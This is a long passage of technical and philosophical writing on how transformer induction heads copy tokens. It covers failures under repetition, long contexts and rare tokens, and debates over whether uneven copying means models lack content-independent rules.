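The extreme case is a string that repeats a single letter. Every match then leads to the right letter, but the preceding letters don't indicate how much the model has copied or when it should stop. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but they often stopped too early or too late when the strings contained long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer for 69 of 250 single-letter strings and for none of the 250 random ones.

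Guo and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, using different methods of encoding position. The table shows how often the models copied strings of just under 2,000 letters without a mistake, averaged over three training runs.

| Position method | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
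| RoPE (rotates queries and keys) | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi (penalises distance) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Value/output rotation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The model in the last row copies by counting. Its first layer can record how far each position is from the start of the original or of the copy, as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Together these remainders identify any distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. Copying stayed nearly perfect up to 5,000 letters, but accuracy on random letters was 0.35% at 5,008. Repeated letters don't reduce its accuracy up to that limit, because it doesn't have to compare letters to find its place. The other models fail because they find their place by content, but their failures don't depend on which letter fills the string.

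### Earlier values of the same key

Repeats of A also matter when a text updates the same piece of information many times. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: valley", then asked for the latest value of every key. Each of the 46 keys had 3 to 400 values, in random order. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values per key, and in many models it reached zero. With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came shortly before the correct one. With more updates, they came from farther back and eventually included values that had never appeared.

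Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but a model's maximum context length made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped. The order of the updates had a large effect. When the updates were in strict sequence instead of random order, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

Adding values also makes the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. All 46 keys received the same number of updates, either 125 or 350, and only the number of keys in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate when asked about two keys and less than 5% accurate when asked about all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits the models independently of length.

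But this version also held constant the number of earlier values for each key, so it shows that reporting many keys is harder than reporting two, but not how the number of earlier values affects accuracy. The result for two keys suggests that a model can find the latest value even when there are more than a hundred outdated ones. A better control would keep the length and the number of questions fixed, and replace earlier values of the tested key with updates to other keys.

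The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of repeating a key from the effect of similar values. All the values of a key belong to one category, so "Pollock" competes with "Braque" and "Basquiat", which follow the same key and are also painters' names. Drawing the earlier values from unrelated categories would show how much of the interference comes from similarity. Even then, the experiment would measure how well the whole model follows an instruction, not how induction heads specifically behave.

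### Tokens that resemble A or B

There are good reasons to expect similar tokens to cause copying errors. Olsson and colleagues suggest that heads such as the translation head may match tokens literally when they read the token embeddings, and more abstractly when they read what earlier layers have added. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes induction heads as attending to the earlier token most similar to the current one, but treats the computation as the same regardless of content.

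Crosbie and Shutova observed induction heads matching words by category in word-classification tasks. When the current word names a piece of furniture, for example, a head attends to tokens that followed other furniture words. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of induction heads reduced performance about as much as removing those heads. Heads can therefore match similar tokens, and this helps the models perform the tasks. But because these tasks reward matching by category, they don't show whether a similar token draws attention away from an exact match.

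How much attention a near match would draw away from the exact match depends on how sharply the head distinguishes degrees of similarity. Suppose the matching score is a constant s times the similarity between two tokens, which is 0.84 for the earlier example of "National" with and without a leading space. With s = 10, the exact match scores 1.6 higher than the near match and gets 83% of the attention against one near match, but only 33% against ten. With s = 30, it scores 4.8 higher and gets 99% against one and 92% against ten. So a head with a large enough s could match purely by similarity and still rarely confuse the two tokens.

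Training can make attention this sharp. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the final token is a noisy, transformed version of one earlier token, so the model has to match by correlation instead of identity. In the paper's simplified model, training can keep enlarging the weights until nearly all the attention goes to the best match. But the other tokens are drawn independently, so none is a deliberate lookalike. The benchmark shows that heads can learn to pick out an inexact match from unrelated tokens, which is easier than picking it out from similar ones.

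The closest thing to direct evidence is the logic-puzzle experiment, in which even models with copy attention failed when all the names were untrained and had nearly the same vector. This is consistent with confusion between similar tokens, though the vectors were unusually similar and the models were small. For B, the March 2023 experiment found that copying a token also raises the scores of similar tokens. This can happen even when the similar tokens don't appear in the context, so it isn't strictly a distractor effect.

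There is little evidence that lookalikes disrupt the copying of ordinary tokens. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have placed an exact match and a controlled lookalike in the same context and measured how they compete. A simple test would compare A B … A′ C … A with A B … D C … A, where A′ resembles A and D doesn't. If B is less likely after the final A in the first sequence, the resemblance is the cause, since the sequences match in length and token positions. Repeating the test with many different tokens as A would show whether copying works less well for tokens with more lookalikes.

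In ordinary text, repeats could easily hide or imitate an effect of token rarity on copying, because common tokens recur more often than rare ones. If "the" has occurred 50 times in a passage and a surname twice, attention split equally among the occurrences gives the correct one 2% for "the" and 50% for the surname. A head that treats every token alike would therefore copy the word after "the" much less strongly than the word after the surname.

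## Distance and long contexts

A longer text makes matching harder even when A has occurred only once before, because every token in the text takes some of the attention. If the correct position scores higher than all the others by the same lead, its share among n tokens is

share = e^lead / (e^lead + n − 1)

If the correct position's score before the softmax is 8 higher than every other position's, it gets about 85% of the attention among 512 tokens, 27% among 8,192 and 2% among 131,072. Each doubling of the text requires a lead about 0.7 larger to keep the same share, so keeping 85% at 131,072 tokens would take a lead of about 13.5.

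### Why attention has to thin out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no softmax head can escape this. Suppose all of a head's scores lie between m and M. The numerator of the softmax is then at most e^M, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^m, so

attention to any one position ≤ e^(M − m) / n

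This limit falls towards zero as n grows, provided that M − m doesn't grow too. M − m can't grow forever in a standard transformer, because the vocabulary is finite and each layer turns a limited range of inputs into a limited range of outputs.

The proof doesn't give a length at which copying fails, because that length depends on the spread M − m. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 across heads in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give one position at most 7% of its attention. But the largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, enough to give one position 95% of the attention among 131,072 tokens if all the others had the lowest possible score. The measurements cover all heads together, so they don't show whether induction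 heads are among those with large spreads.

They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was 98.6% accurate on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Thinning attention is probably only part of the reason for the drop, since a larger set also contains more items nearly as large as the largest. Sharpening the attention whenever it was too spread out raised accuracy on the two larger sets only to 57.7% and 14.0%.

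### Keeping attention sharp

Other remedies change the attention function before or during training. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies all the scores by s × ln n, where n is the context length and each head learns its own s. If this multiplier is 1 at 512 tokens, it is about 1.9 at 131,072. A lead of 8 then becomes 15.1, and the correct position gets 97% of the attention instead of 2%. The formula uses a logarithm because, when a model learned a separate multiplier for each length in an experiment, the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve.

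Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then hid a seven-digit number in longer texts and asked the models for it. The model with the new function retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, whereas the ordinary model failed beyond short texts. The test exaggerates the difference because Nakanishi also changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training, which made the ordinary model worse even on short texts.

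*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) studies a model that combines ordinary attention with a kind that needs less compute. Multiplying the attention scores by 1.5 at every position improved retrieval from long texts somewhat, but a multiplier that grew with position improved it more, so sharpening attention uniformly did not produce the full gain.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with a function that can give a position exactly zero attention. In one form, a position whose score is at least 1 higher than every other gets all the attention, however long the text is. Their version also learns how to adjust the scores to the length. After training on 64-token texts, a small model was 95.3% accurate at 65,000 tokens on associative recall, in which the model has to supply what went with a given key earlier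 in the text. This is close to what induction heads do, so matching by content can extend to texts a thousand times longer than those in training. This also required a suitable position encoding, which helped every attention function they compared.

### The preference for recent positions

Distance can matter separately from length, because some induction heads favour recent positions. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tested a two-layer model on random sequences in which A was followed first by B and later by C. At a third A, the model gave B and C about the same probability, unless the second A was within about four tokens of the end. In that case, it gave C a clearly higher probability.

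The induction head also gave more attention to recent tokens in random sequences of 48 tokens, even after the researcher removed the position embeddings and all but one of the first layer's eight heads. The suggested cause is that a first-layer head that attends evenly to everything so far writes the average of the vectors it reads, and averages of unrelated vectors shrink as their number grows. For vectors of length 1, the average of 2 has a length of about 0.71 and the average of 50 about 0.14, so the length of the average indicates the token's position.

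The researcher offers this explanation tentatively, and it doesn't show why a smaller average should attract more attention. It also could hardly produce a preference for recent tokens far into a long text, because the length of the average falls only from 0.032 to 0.022 between the 1,000th and 2,000th tokens.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, tracked the preference for recent positions during training. They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch and, at intervals, gave them the 500 most frequent tokens in random order, twice. In a small model trained on Wikipedia articles, the induction heads started with no such preference, but one developed over the first 3,000 steps and then levelled off. This is compatible with the averaging explanation, since an untrained head has not learned weights that turn a vector's size into attention.

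These induction heads were very weak, though. Their average score for attending to the correct position rose from 0.0007 to only 0.0024, and reached only 0.05 in a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also attended to the tokens after the correct one, with attention falling by about 28% with each token. The models trained on web text had more complicated patterns, so the researchers did not calculate a recency preference for them.

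This kind of preference applies to every token, so it doesn't make copying depend on which tokens A and B are. But it puts a distant match at a disadvantage before the head compares any tokens.

### Copying from 250 tokens back

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* tested copying at a fixed distance in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read 500 common single-token English words in random order, then the word at position 250 again. The table gives the probability each model then assigned to the word at position 251, averaged over 5,000 shuffles.

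| Base model | All heads working | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

These probabilities are very low, and in three of the four models they are below the 0.2% chance of picking the correct word at random from the 500. Removing random heads often raised the probability, ninefold in Llama, which suggests that other heads normally suppress copying here. In Gemma, removing 100 heads of either kind did great damage. The contrast there is clearest with 30 heads removed, when the probability was 0.2% without the induction heads and 2.2% without random ones.

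Thinning could account for some of the weakness. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the right token 92% of the time in the earlier test with a one-token pattern and a gap of ten tokens. A lead of 4 in attention score would give the correct position 82% of the attention among 13 tokens, but only 10% among 501. The model may also copy less when a word recurs after 500 words without a repeat, because those words are good evidence that the text doesn't repeat itself. The experiment tested only one length and one distance, so it can't separate these explanations.

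A second experiment in the same study gave the models a reason to copy. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the tenth list. The instruction-tuned Llama moved on to the correct next letter 98% of the time, although the context by then held more than 260 letters. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 28%, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 90%. In the base Llama, however, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. A context of a few hundred tokens evidently doesn't prevent copying, but the list to be copied was always close by, so distance may still matter.

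### When a repeated word turns into other text

A model fails in a different way when it has to repeat one word many times. After enough repeats, it starts producing unrelated text, which sometimes resembles its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this to the way models handle the first token of a text.

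The first token often serves as an attention sink, which heads attend to when no other token is relevant. Yona and colleagues found that several models create the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and then one or two neurons in an early MLP layer detect the mark and add very large values to that token's vector. These values cause later heads to attend to the token.

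In Llama-2-7B, the heads that mark the first token tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no other token to attend to, so it attends to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. But when a head attends to 1,000 copies of a word, it averages 1,000 identical vectors, so its output is almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. The neurons then respond to the repeats as they would to a first token, and the repeats become sinks.

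The words before the repeats can prevent this only while they receive enough of the attention. Suppose there are five of them, each with a score 5 higher than a repeat's. They get 94% of the attention when there are 50 repeats, 43% when there are 1,000 and 7% when there are 10,000. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference between a long run and a single token disappears as the run grows, through the same thinning of attention that weakens a match.

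Creating an attention sink took about 450 repeats of a word in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. The effect also depended on the word, and some words never became sinks in Llama-2. Different first-layer heads in Llama-2 handle different groups of tokens, so a mixture of tokens from one group can have the same effect as exact repetition.

The repair holds the responsible neuron at its ordinary value for every token except the first. Yona and colleagues give examples in which the repaired models keep repeating the word, but did not measure how often the repair works. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in three models, though Mistral's fell slightly on all five.

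This looks like a failure of something the induction circuit depends on, not of the circuit itself. In a run of one word, an induction head can't copy the wrong successor, and the repair leaves all the attention heads unchanged. But Yona and colleagues did not record what the induction heads do during the drift, so it isn't certain that they would still copy correctly if the rest of the model worked normally.

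Long runs can also cause the opposite error, in which a model never stops repeating. Guo and colleagues prove that this must eventually happen in certain transformers without rotating position encodings if the software rounds after every addition. With 8 significant binary digits, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so further repeats no longer change the total or the prediction. With more digits, this would happen only after a far longer run.

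### Exact copying in recent models

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested whether GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro could copy strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, each drawn from a pair such as 0 and 1. They also asked the models to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%, although every input was far shorter than the models' context limits.

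The researchers chose strings with many repeated parts, so this decline isn't due to length alone. In a string made from only two symbols, length also creates ambiguity. Any given run of 10 symbols occurs about four times in 4,000 random symbols but is unlikely to occur even once in 128, so a match long enough to identify the right place in a short string is ambiguous in a long one. At a fixed length of 1,000, accuracy fell in all three models as the strings became more repetitive. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that frontier models copy random text almost perfectly. In these tests, ambiguous matches seem to reduce accuracy much more than thinning does.

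Wen and colleagues' remedy lets a model copy by position. They give each token a row and a column, starting a new row at each line break, so that the token to copy is always at a fixed offset in the previous row. One-layer models with these coordinates perfectly copied strings made up of two symbols at up to 1,000 times their training length. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same kind of strings, without the new coordinates, did not eliminate its errors.

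*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) also reports that the strongest of three frontier models scored well below perfect when copying exact passages, though whole-passage accuracy is a strict measure.

Copying a few thousand symbols is weak evidence of how well a model copies across 100,000 tokens, where attention should thin the most. Smaller models may show the effect at shorter lengths. For example, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models trained as baselines for the copying output head got steadily worse at repeating random tokens within 2,048 tokens.

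### Whether length harms rare tokens more

None of the experiments described above varied both length and rarity. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* used only frequent words and acknowledges that other tokens might give different results. Mistry and colleagues used only the most frequent tokens, and the test of common and rare tokens in the Pythia models kept the gap at ten tokens.

There are reasons to expect rare tokens to suffer more, even if length affects every token in the same way. Suppose a common A scores 8 above its rivals and a rare A only 6, because training has shaped its vectors less. The correct position would then get these shares of the attention:

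| Tokens in the context | Common A (lead of 8) | Rare A (lead of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99% | 93% |
| 512 | 85% | 44% |
| 8,192 | 27% | 5% |
| 131,072 | 2% | 0.3% |

In a short context, the attention shares on the correct position are so high for both tokens that they barely differ. The gap widens to 41 percentage points at 512 tokens, then shrinks as both shares approach zero. But the odds of attending to the correct position are 7.4 times higher for the common token at every length. An experiment that measured only accuracy could therefore show that length harms rare tokens more, less or equally, depending on the lengths compared.

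The same can happen with B. Suppose full attention raises any token's logit by 12, and a common B needs a rise of 5 to become the top prediction while a rare B needs 9. The common one needs 42% of the attention and the rare one 75%. Even if the head treats them identically, with a lead of 8, copying would fail beyond about 1,000 tokens for the rare one and about 4,200 for the common one.

In ordinary text, the last occurrence of a rare token tends to be further back than that of a common one, so a head that favours recent positions would copy what followed it less strongly. This works against the advantage that rare tokens get from having fewer competing matches, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

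## Whether uneven copying refutes indifference to content

Language models copy some tokens much better than others, and *Illusion or Algorithm?* counts this against the idea that they copy by following a symbolic rule. Written out, the argument is:

1. A symbolic rule treats every value of its variables alike.
2. Language models copy common tokens more accurately than rare ones.
3. Therefore, language models do not copy by following a symbolic rule.

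The accuracy figures support the second premise well. The first premise is plausible if "alike" means "by the same operation", since nearly any symbolic rule prescribes the same steps for every value. But the argument needs "alike" to mean "with equal success", which doesn't follow from using the same steps.

A faulty computer chip illustrates the difference. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. The chip used the same procedure for every division, which involved looking up values in a table of about a thousand entries, but five entries were missing. Divisions that didn't need those five came out right. The chip was still following a symbolic procedure, even though its errors depended on which numbers it was dividing.

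A transformer's embeddings and unembeddings are also a table, and one bad entry could spoil the copying of one token. But the analogy is loose, because each entry in the Pentium's table served a vast number of divisions, whereas each entry in a transformer's table serves a single token. Far more of the transformer's behaviour could therefore be specific to individual tokens. The Pentium example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but the conclusion could still be true.

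*Illusion or Algorithm?* also argues from the fact that accuracy varies with how a task is set up. In one task, each example lists four tokens and then repeats one of them after an arrow. The repeated token always comes from the same place in the list, and the model has to pick the token in that place from a new list. Pythia-12B was right 78% of the time for the first token, 22% for the second, 30% for the third and 90% for the last. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with 88%, 40%, 34% and 99%. "Copy the second token" is no more complicated a rule than "copy the last", so these models probably lack a general procedure for picking a token by its place. But this test, like the one with random gaps, used only common words, so it doesn't show whether copying depends on which tokens are involved.

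### Errors that track content

Errors count against the claim that a computer applies its rules to all numbers alike only if their rate depends on the numbers, as the Pentium's division errors did. Bit flips caused by stray particles don't count, because they are equally likely whatever number the memory holds.

Given the same input, a transformer computes the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences, so every error has a cause in the input. That cause might be the length of the text, the position of the match, the neighbouring tokens or the token itself. If a model fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the token, nearly every token will fail between 2 and 20 times in 1,000 random sequences, so a token that fails 60 times is itself part of the cause. The differences between tokens in the March 2023 experiment were also too large to be chance, so some of the unevenness depends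 on the token.

It is less clear that such errors depend on *content*. If someone had swapped a common token with a rare one throughout the training text before training, the model would have copied the formerly rare token well and the formerly common one badly, because token vectors normally start out as random numbers. How well the model copies a token would then depend on how the training text used it, not on what it stands for. The training procedure is therefore indifferent to the identity of tokens, even though the trained model is not. This supports the copying rule only a little, because the rule is a claim about trained models.

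### Competence and performance

The best-known reply to arguments of this kind comes from an older debate about people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with it. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English grammar, but most people can't make sense of it. Chomsky's followers attribute this to limited memory, not to a gap in people's knowledge of grammar.

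The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the distinction in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argues against neural networks as models of the mind. A conventional computer keeps its program separate from its memory. If it fails on a long input, an engineer can add memory without changing the program, so it makes sense to say the program could always handle such inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network has no such separation, because adding units changes the network's own structure.

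Applied to copying, the reply runs as follows:

1. A system can follow a rule and still fail when something outside the rule interferes.
2. Uneven copying comes from such interference, for example from poorly trained vectors.
3. Therefore, uneven copying does not show that the rule is absent.

The weak point is the second premise, which can excuse any failure. For example, one could describe a plain lookup table with no entry for some token as following a fully general copying rule that suffers interference from the missing entry.

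*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, accepts the reply in principle and limits it in the same way. Sceptics often use the distinction to say that a model's good results need not reflect a real ability. Millière and Buckner point out that it "cuts both ways", since errors need not mean that the ability is missing. But they add that claims about interfering factors need independent evidence, which is often lacking even in research on humans. Without it, people can invoke such factors simply to protect a theory from bad results.

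To get independent evidence that some factor interferes with copying, researchers would have to identify it by something other than the failure it is supposed to explain, then remove it without changing the heads that copy. The repair for models that drift into other text while repeating one word comes close, since it changes only a neuron that helps create attention sinks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection also applies less neatly to transformers than to the networks of 1988. A transformer can process a longer text with the same weights, so its context acts as a kind of memory that can grow without a change of program. Millière and Buckner compare the residual stream to a computer's addressable memory, because heads write to particular parts of it and read from them later. However, a rare token's vectors are part of the weights, not the context, so improving them changes the model, though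 not its heads. Whether poor vectors count as interference therefore depends on which part of the model is supposed to follow the rule.

### The argument from location

A more specific reply says where the loss occurs. Its premises are:

1. A copied token passes through an input vector, the match, the copy and the final scoring.
2. The claim that copying works whatever A and B are concerns the match and the copy.
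3. The uneven results come from the input vectors or the final scoring.

If all three premises are true, the measured failures are not evidence against the claim that induction heads are indifferent to content. The second premise is a fair reading of Olsson and colleagues, who were describing heads. Experiments could test the third, which makes this reply better than a general appeal to performance.

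Indifference to content also requires that matching and copying each work the same way for every token, in some nontrivial sense. Passing every token through the same weights isn't enough. For example, a network could have a separate input unit for each of 50,000 tokens, followed by one matrix with 50,000 rows. All tokens go through the same matrix, but each uses only its own row, so the matrix can store any response to any token and the network is a lookup table.

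Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific steps. A step is content-specific if it gives suitable results only because of the particular contents it connects. For instance, a network trained to label photographs links images of trains to the word "train", but this link doesn't help it label an image of a cherry. A step is non-content-specific if it applies the same procedure to every input and that procedure is right whatever the input is. Shea's example is the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies". It contains particular contents rather than variables, but the same inference would be just as good with any other contents.

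Shea applies this distinction to patterns of activity across a network, because at lower levels all networks multiply, add and apply the same simple functions, even those that have only memorised their answers. Shared weights are therefore not enough to show that a network is indifferent to content.

The size of the heads is better evidence. In GPT-2 small, each head's copying weights are two 768-by-64 matrices, about 98,000 numbers in total. That is roughly two numbers for each token in the vocabulary, whereas storing an unrelated output vector for every token would take at least 64 per token. The head therefore can't be a lookup table like the one above, and must use something the tokens' vectors have in common. This doesn't guarantee that all tokens share that feature, and rare ones may not.

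### Experiments that would locate the loss

Suppose a model gives the correct position 90% of its attention when the tokens are common and 60% when they are rare, with copying strengths of 12 and 5 respectively. In the simple circuit, B's gain is attention multiplied by copying strength, so it is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 for the common token and 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 for the rare one. Three interventions on the trained model could show where this gap comes from.

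One test is to correct the attention by giving all of it to B's position, as Singh and colleagues did in their character-labelling network. In the example, the gains become 12 and 5. The gap between them shrinks only from 7.8 to 7, so matching accounted for only a small part of it.

A second approach is to replace a poor input vector with a good one. A researcher could retrain only the rare token's input vector, on texts in which the token recurs, and freeze everything else. Borrowing a common token's vector wouldn't work, because the model would then be reading the common token. If the rare token's gain rose from 5 to 11 after retraining, the heads could evidently handle the token once it reached them in a usable form. The model must have separate input and output vectors, as Pythia does, because otherwise the retraining would also alter the final scoring. The researcher would also need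 to check that the new vector works through the induction heads, since training might find one that makes the MLP layers favour B directly.

The third is to read the head's output before the final scoring. A researcher could train a simple decoder on common tokens to identify the token a head attended to, using the head's output and the tokens' input vectors but no unembeddings. The researcher would then test whether the decoder identifies rare tokens just as well.

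| Intervention | If rare tokens catch up | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention to B's position | The match was the weak step | The loss is in B's input vector, the copy or the final scoring |
| Retrained input vector for B | The old vector was at fault | The loss is in the copy or the final scoring |
| Decoding the head's output | The head passes B on, and the loss comes later | The head's output doesn't identify B well enough |

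If attention is the problem, retraining A's input vector would show whether that vector or the matching weights cause it.

However, a decoder can recover information that the model does not use. Millière and Buckner compare such decoders to a device that reads the ripples in a pond and works out which block letters somebody threw in, though the pond makes no use of that information. A decoder might likewise recover a rare token from traces in the head's output that do not affect the model's prediction. Inserting the output into another run and measuring what changes, as Feucht and colleagues did, would guard against this.

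The argument from location fails if rare tokens still lag behind after receiving both good vectors and full attention, and the decoder shows that the head's own output is the weak point. The copy itself would then work better for some tokens than for others. It would also fail if a head favoured particular pairs. In the simple circuit, A and B contribute separately to the rise in B's logit, so for any two As and two Bs,

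rise(A₁, B₁) / rise(A₁, B₂) = rise(A₂, B₁) / rise(A₂, B₂)

Suppose B₁ gains 12 and B₂ gains 6 after A₁. If B₁ gains 8 after A₂, B₂ should gain 4. If B₂ gains 9 instead, the head has probably stored a connection between A₂ and B₂. The test has to be run on one head at a time, because the sum of several heads can violate the equation even when each head satisfies it.

None of the studies of rare tokens described earlier ran these tests on the finished model. Lazić and colleagues partly support the argument from location, since freezing or resetting the vectors restored copying of untrained tokens. But the rest of the network could adapt to these changes during training, and because each token used the same vector for input and output, we can't tell from the results whether the vectors failed as inputs or as outputs.

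### One ability, two mechanisms

Even if a model copied equally well in all cases, that would not prove that it used a single operation for all of them. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs of 16 lines, such as "k=2" or "j=k", each program followed by a question about the value of one letter. To answer, the model had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore the others.

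The model first learned a shortcut, answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This was right surprisingly often because long chains tended to start there. Accuracy stayed at about 56% for thousands of training steps, then climbed above 99.9%. Wu and colleagues traced the improvement to a general mechanism by changing the number at the start of the chain, running the model again and copying activations from this second run into the first. The model passed the number along the chain one assignment at a time, and one attention head took part in two different steps of this process.

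But the finished model still mostly used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and it used the general mechanism where the shortcut would have failed. Accuracy was almost perfect throughout, so no one could have found the two mechanisms from the answers alone.

Other results from the same model support the idea that transformers can handle values separately from the operations on them. Wu and colleagues found 10 dimensions of the residual stream that carried the numbers and 26 that carried the letters. Swapping only the number dimensions between two programs changed the model's answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping the letter dimensions did so 87% of the time. The rest of the mechanism processed the swapped values in the same way, as a computer program does when the value of a variable changes.

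But there were only ten digits and 26 letters, and all of them occurred in training. The number of dimensions matches the number of symbols in both cases, so the model may have set aside roughly one dimension for each familiar symbol. The experiments don't show whether a new symbol would have fit.

### Marcus's demand

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that new symbols are the real test. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) and *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he held that people learn rules over variables, and that these rules apply even to items outside the "training space", the range of features the learner has encountered. Anyone who has understood "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily" can complete "a blicket is a ..." without ever having seen a blicket.

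Marcus showed the problem with a small network that had to output the same binary number it received. He trained it on even numbers, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, the network copied the other digits but still ended with 0, whereas people who see a few such examples usually copy the final 1 as well. The connections to each output unit are trained separately, so practice in copying the first digit does nothing for the unit responsible for the last, which had only learned to stay off.

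A transformer's output layer has the same structure, since the unembedding of B consists of the connections to B's output unit. Training on other tokens can improve the shared matching and copying weights, but if B is never the correct answer, training only lowers its score. A model could have matching and copying weights that work for every token and still fail Marcus's test at the output layer, as the standard transformer did with untrained names in the logic puzzles.

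Marcus accepted that some neural networks could pass. A network that uses one unit for a variable and passes on that unit's value will copy new values. In his view, though, such a network succeeds because it implements a rule over variables, so it is not an alternative to one. The copy head that Godey and Artzi built seems to be such a network, since it doesn't rely on trained output vectors.

People may not meet the strictest form of the demand. "Blicket" is a new word, but it is made of familiar sounds and letters. The closest equivalent for a language model is a new string of familiar tokens, and models copy those well. A token the model has never trained on is more like a character from an unknown script, which most people would struggle to write from memory after a single glance. Testing models on untrained tokens may therefore be an unfair way to compare them with people, but it seems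 a fair test of the claim that copying works whatever tokens A and B are.

### Models built to ignore token identity

A language model can be completely indifferent to the identity of its tokens. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, define such a model by a simple condition. If π is any one-to-one exchange of the tokens in the vocabulary, then

p(x₁, ..., xₙ) = p(π(x₁), ..., π(xₙ))

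A model that works with letters must therefore give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, since replacing each letter in the first consistently with another gives the second.

Huang and colleagues built one by giving every token a new random vector for each training text and keeping that vector fixed within the text. The model could therefore never learn anything about particular tokens. The output layer used the same random vectors as the input, so no token had an output vector of its own to train. This removes the obstacle Marcus identified.

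They compared these models with standard ones of the same size (150 million parameters) on a task close to pure induction. The model reads a list of random pairs, such as "A->2 C->4", and then has to complete one of them. Each figure is the accuracy on 1,000 examples.

| Training text | Vocabulary | Standard model | Lexinvariant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | characters | 48.5% | 91.8% |
| The Pile | 32,000 tokens | 21.5% | 92.1% |
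| Wikipedia | characters | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Wikipedia | 32,000 tokens | 8.8% | 59.4% |
| GitHub code | characters | 42.4% | 86.7% |
| GitHub code | 32,000 tokens | 4.3% | 80.2% |

The standard models do much worse with the larger vocabulary, while two of the three lexinvariant models do about equally well with either. We would expect this if the standard models handled rare tokens badly, since most entries in a large vocabulary are rare. But it doesn't prove that they do, because their training also made it less necessary to learn to rely on the context alone.

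The lexinvariant models' mistakes matter more for the argument. These models satisfy the strictest available definition of indifference to token identity, yet they get between 8% and 41% of the answers wrong. Their errors are also uneven within a single text. If two tokens receive similar vectors, the model may confuse them, while a third token with a more distinctive vector causes no trouble. This is possible because the models meet the definition only on average over many draws of the random vectors. Errors that depend on a token's vector are therefore compatible with indifference to the token, as long as the vector doesn't depend on which token it is. In an ordinary model the vector does depend on the token, so this defense of the copying rule doesn't apply.

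Complete indifference to content also makes prediction worse. A lexinvariant model has no fixed token meanings and must infer them from the patterns in each text. After 511 characters, the character-level model had a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the standard model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, because most tokens occur only once or not at all in a text of that length. Training a model to predict ordinary text therefore strongly favors learning about particular tokens.

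### People recall common words better too

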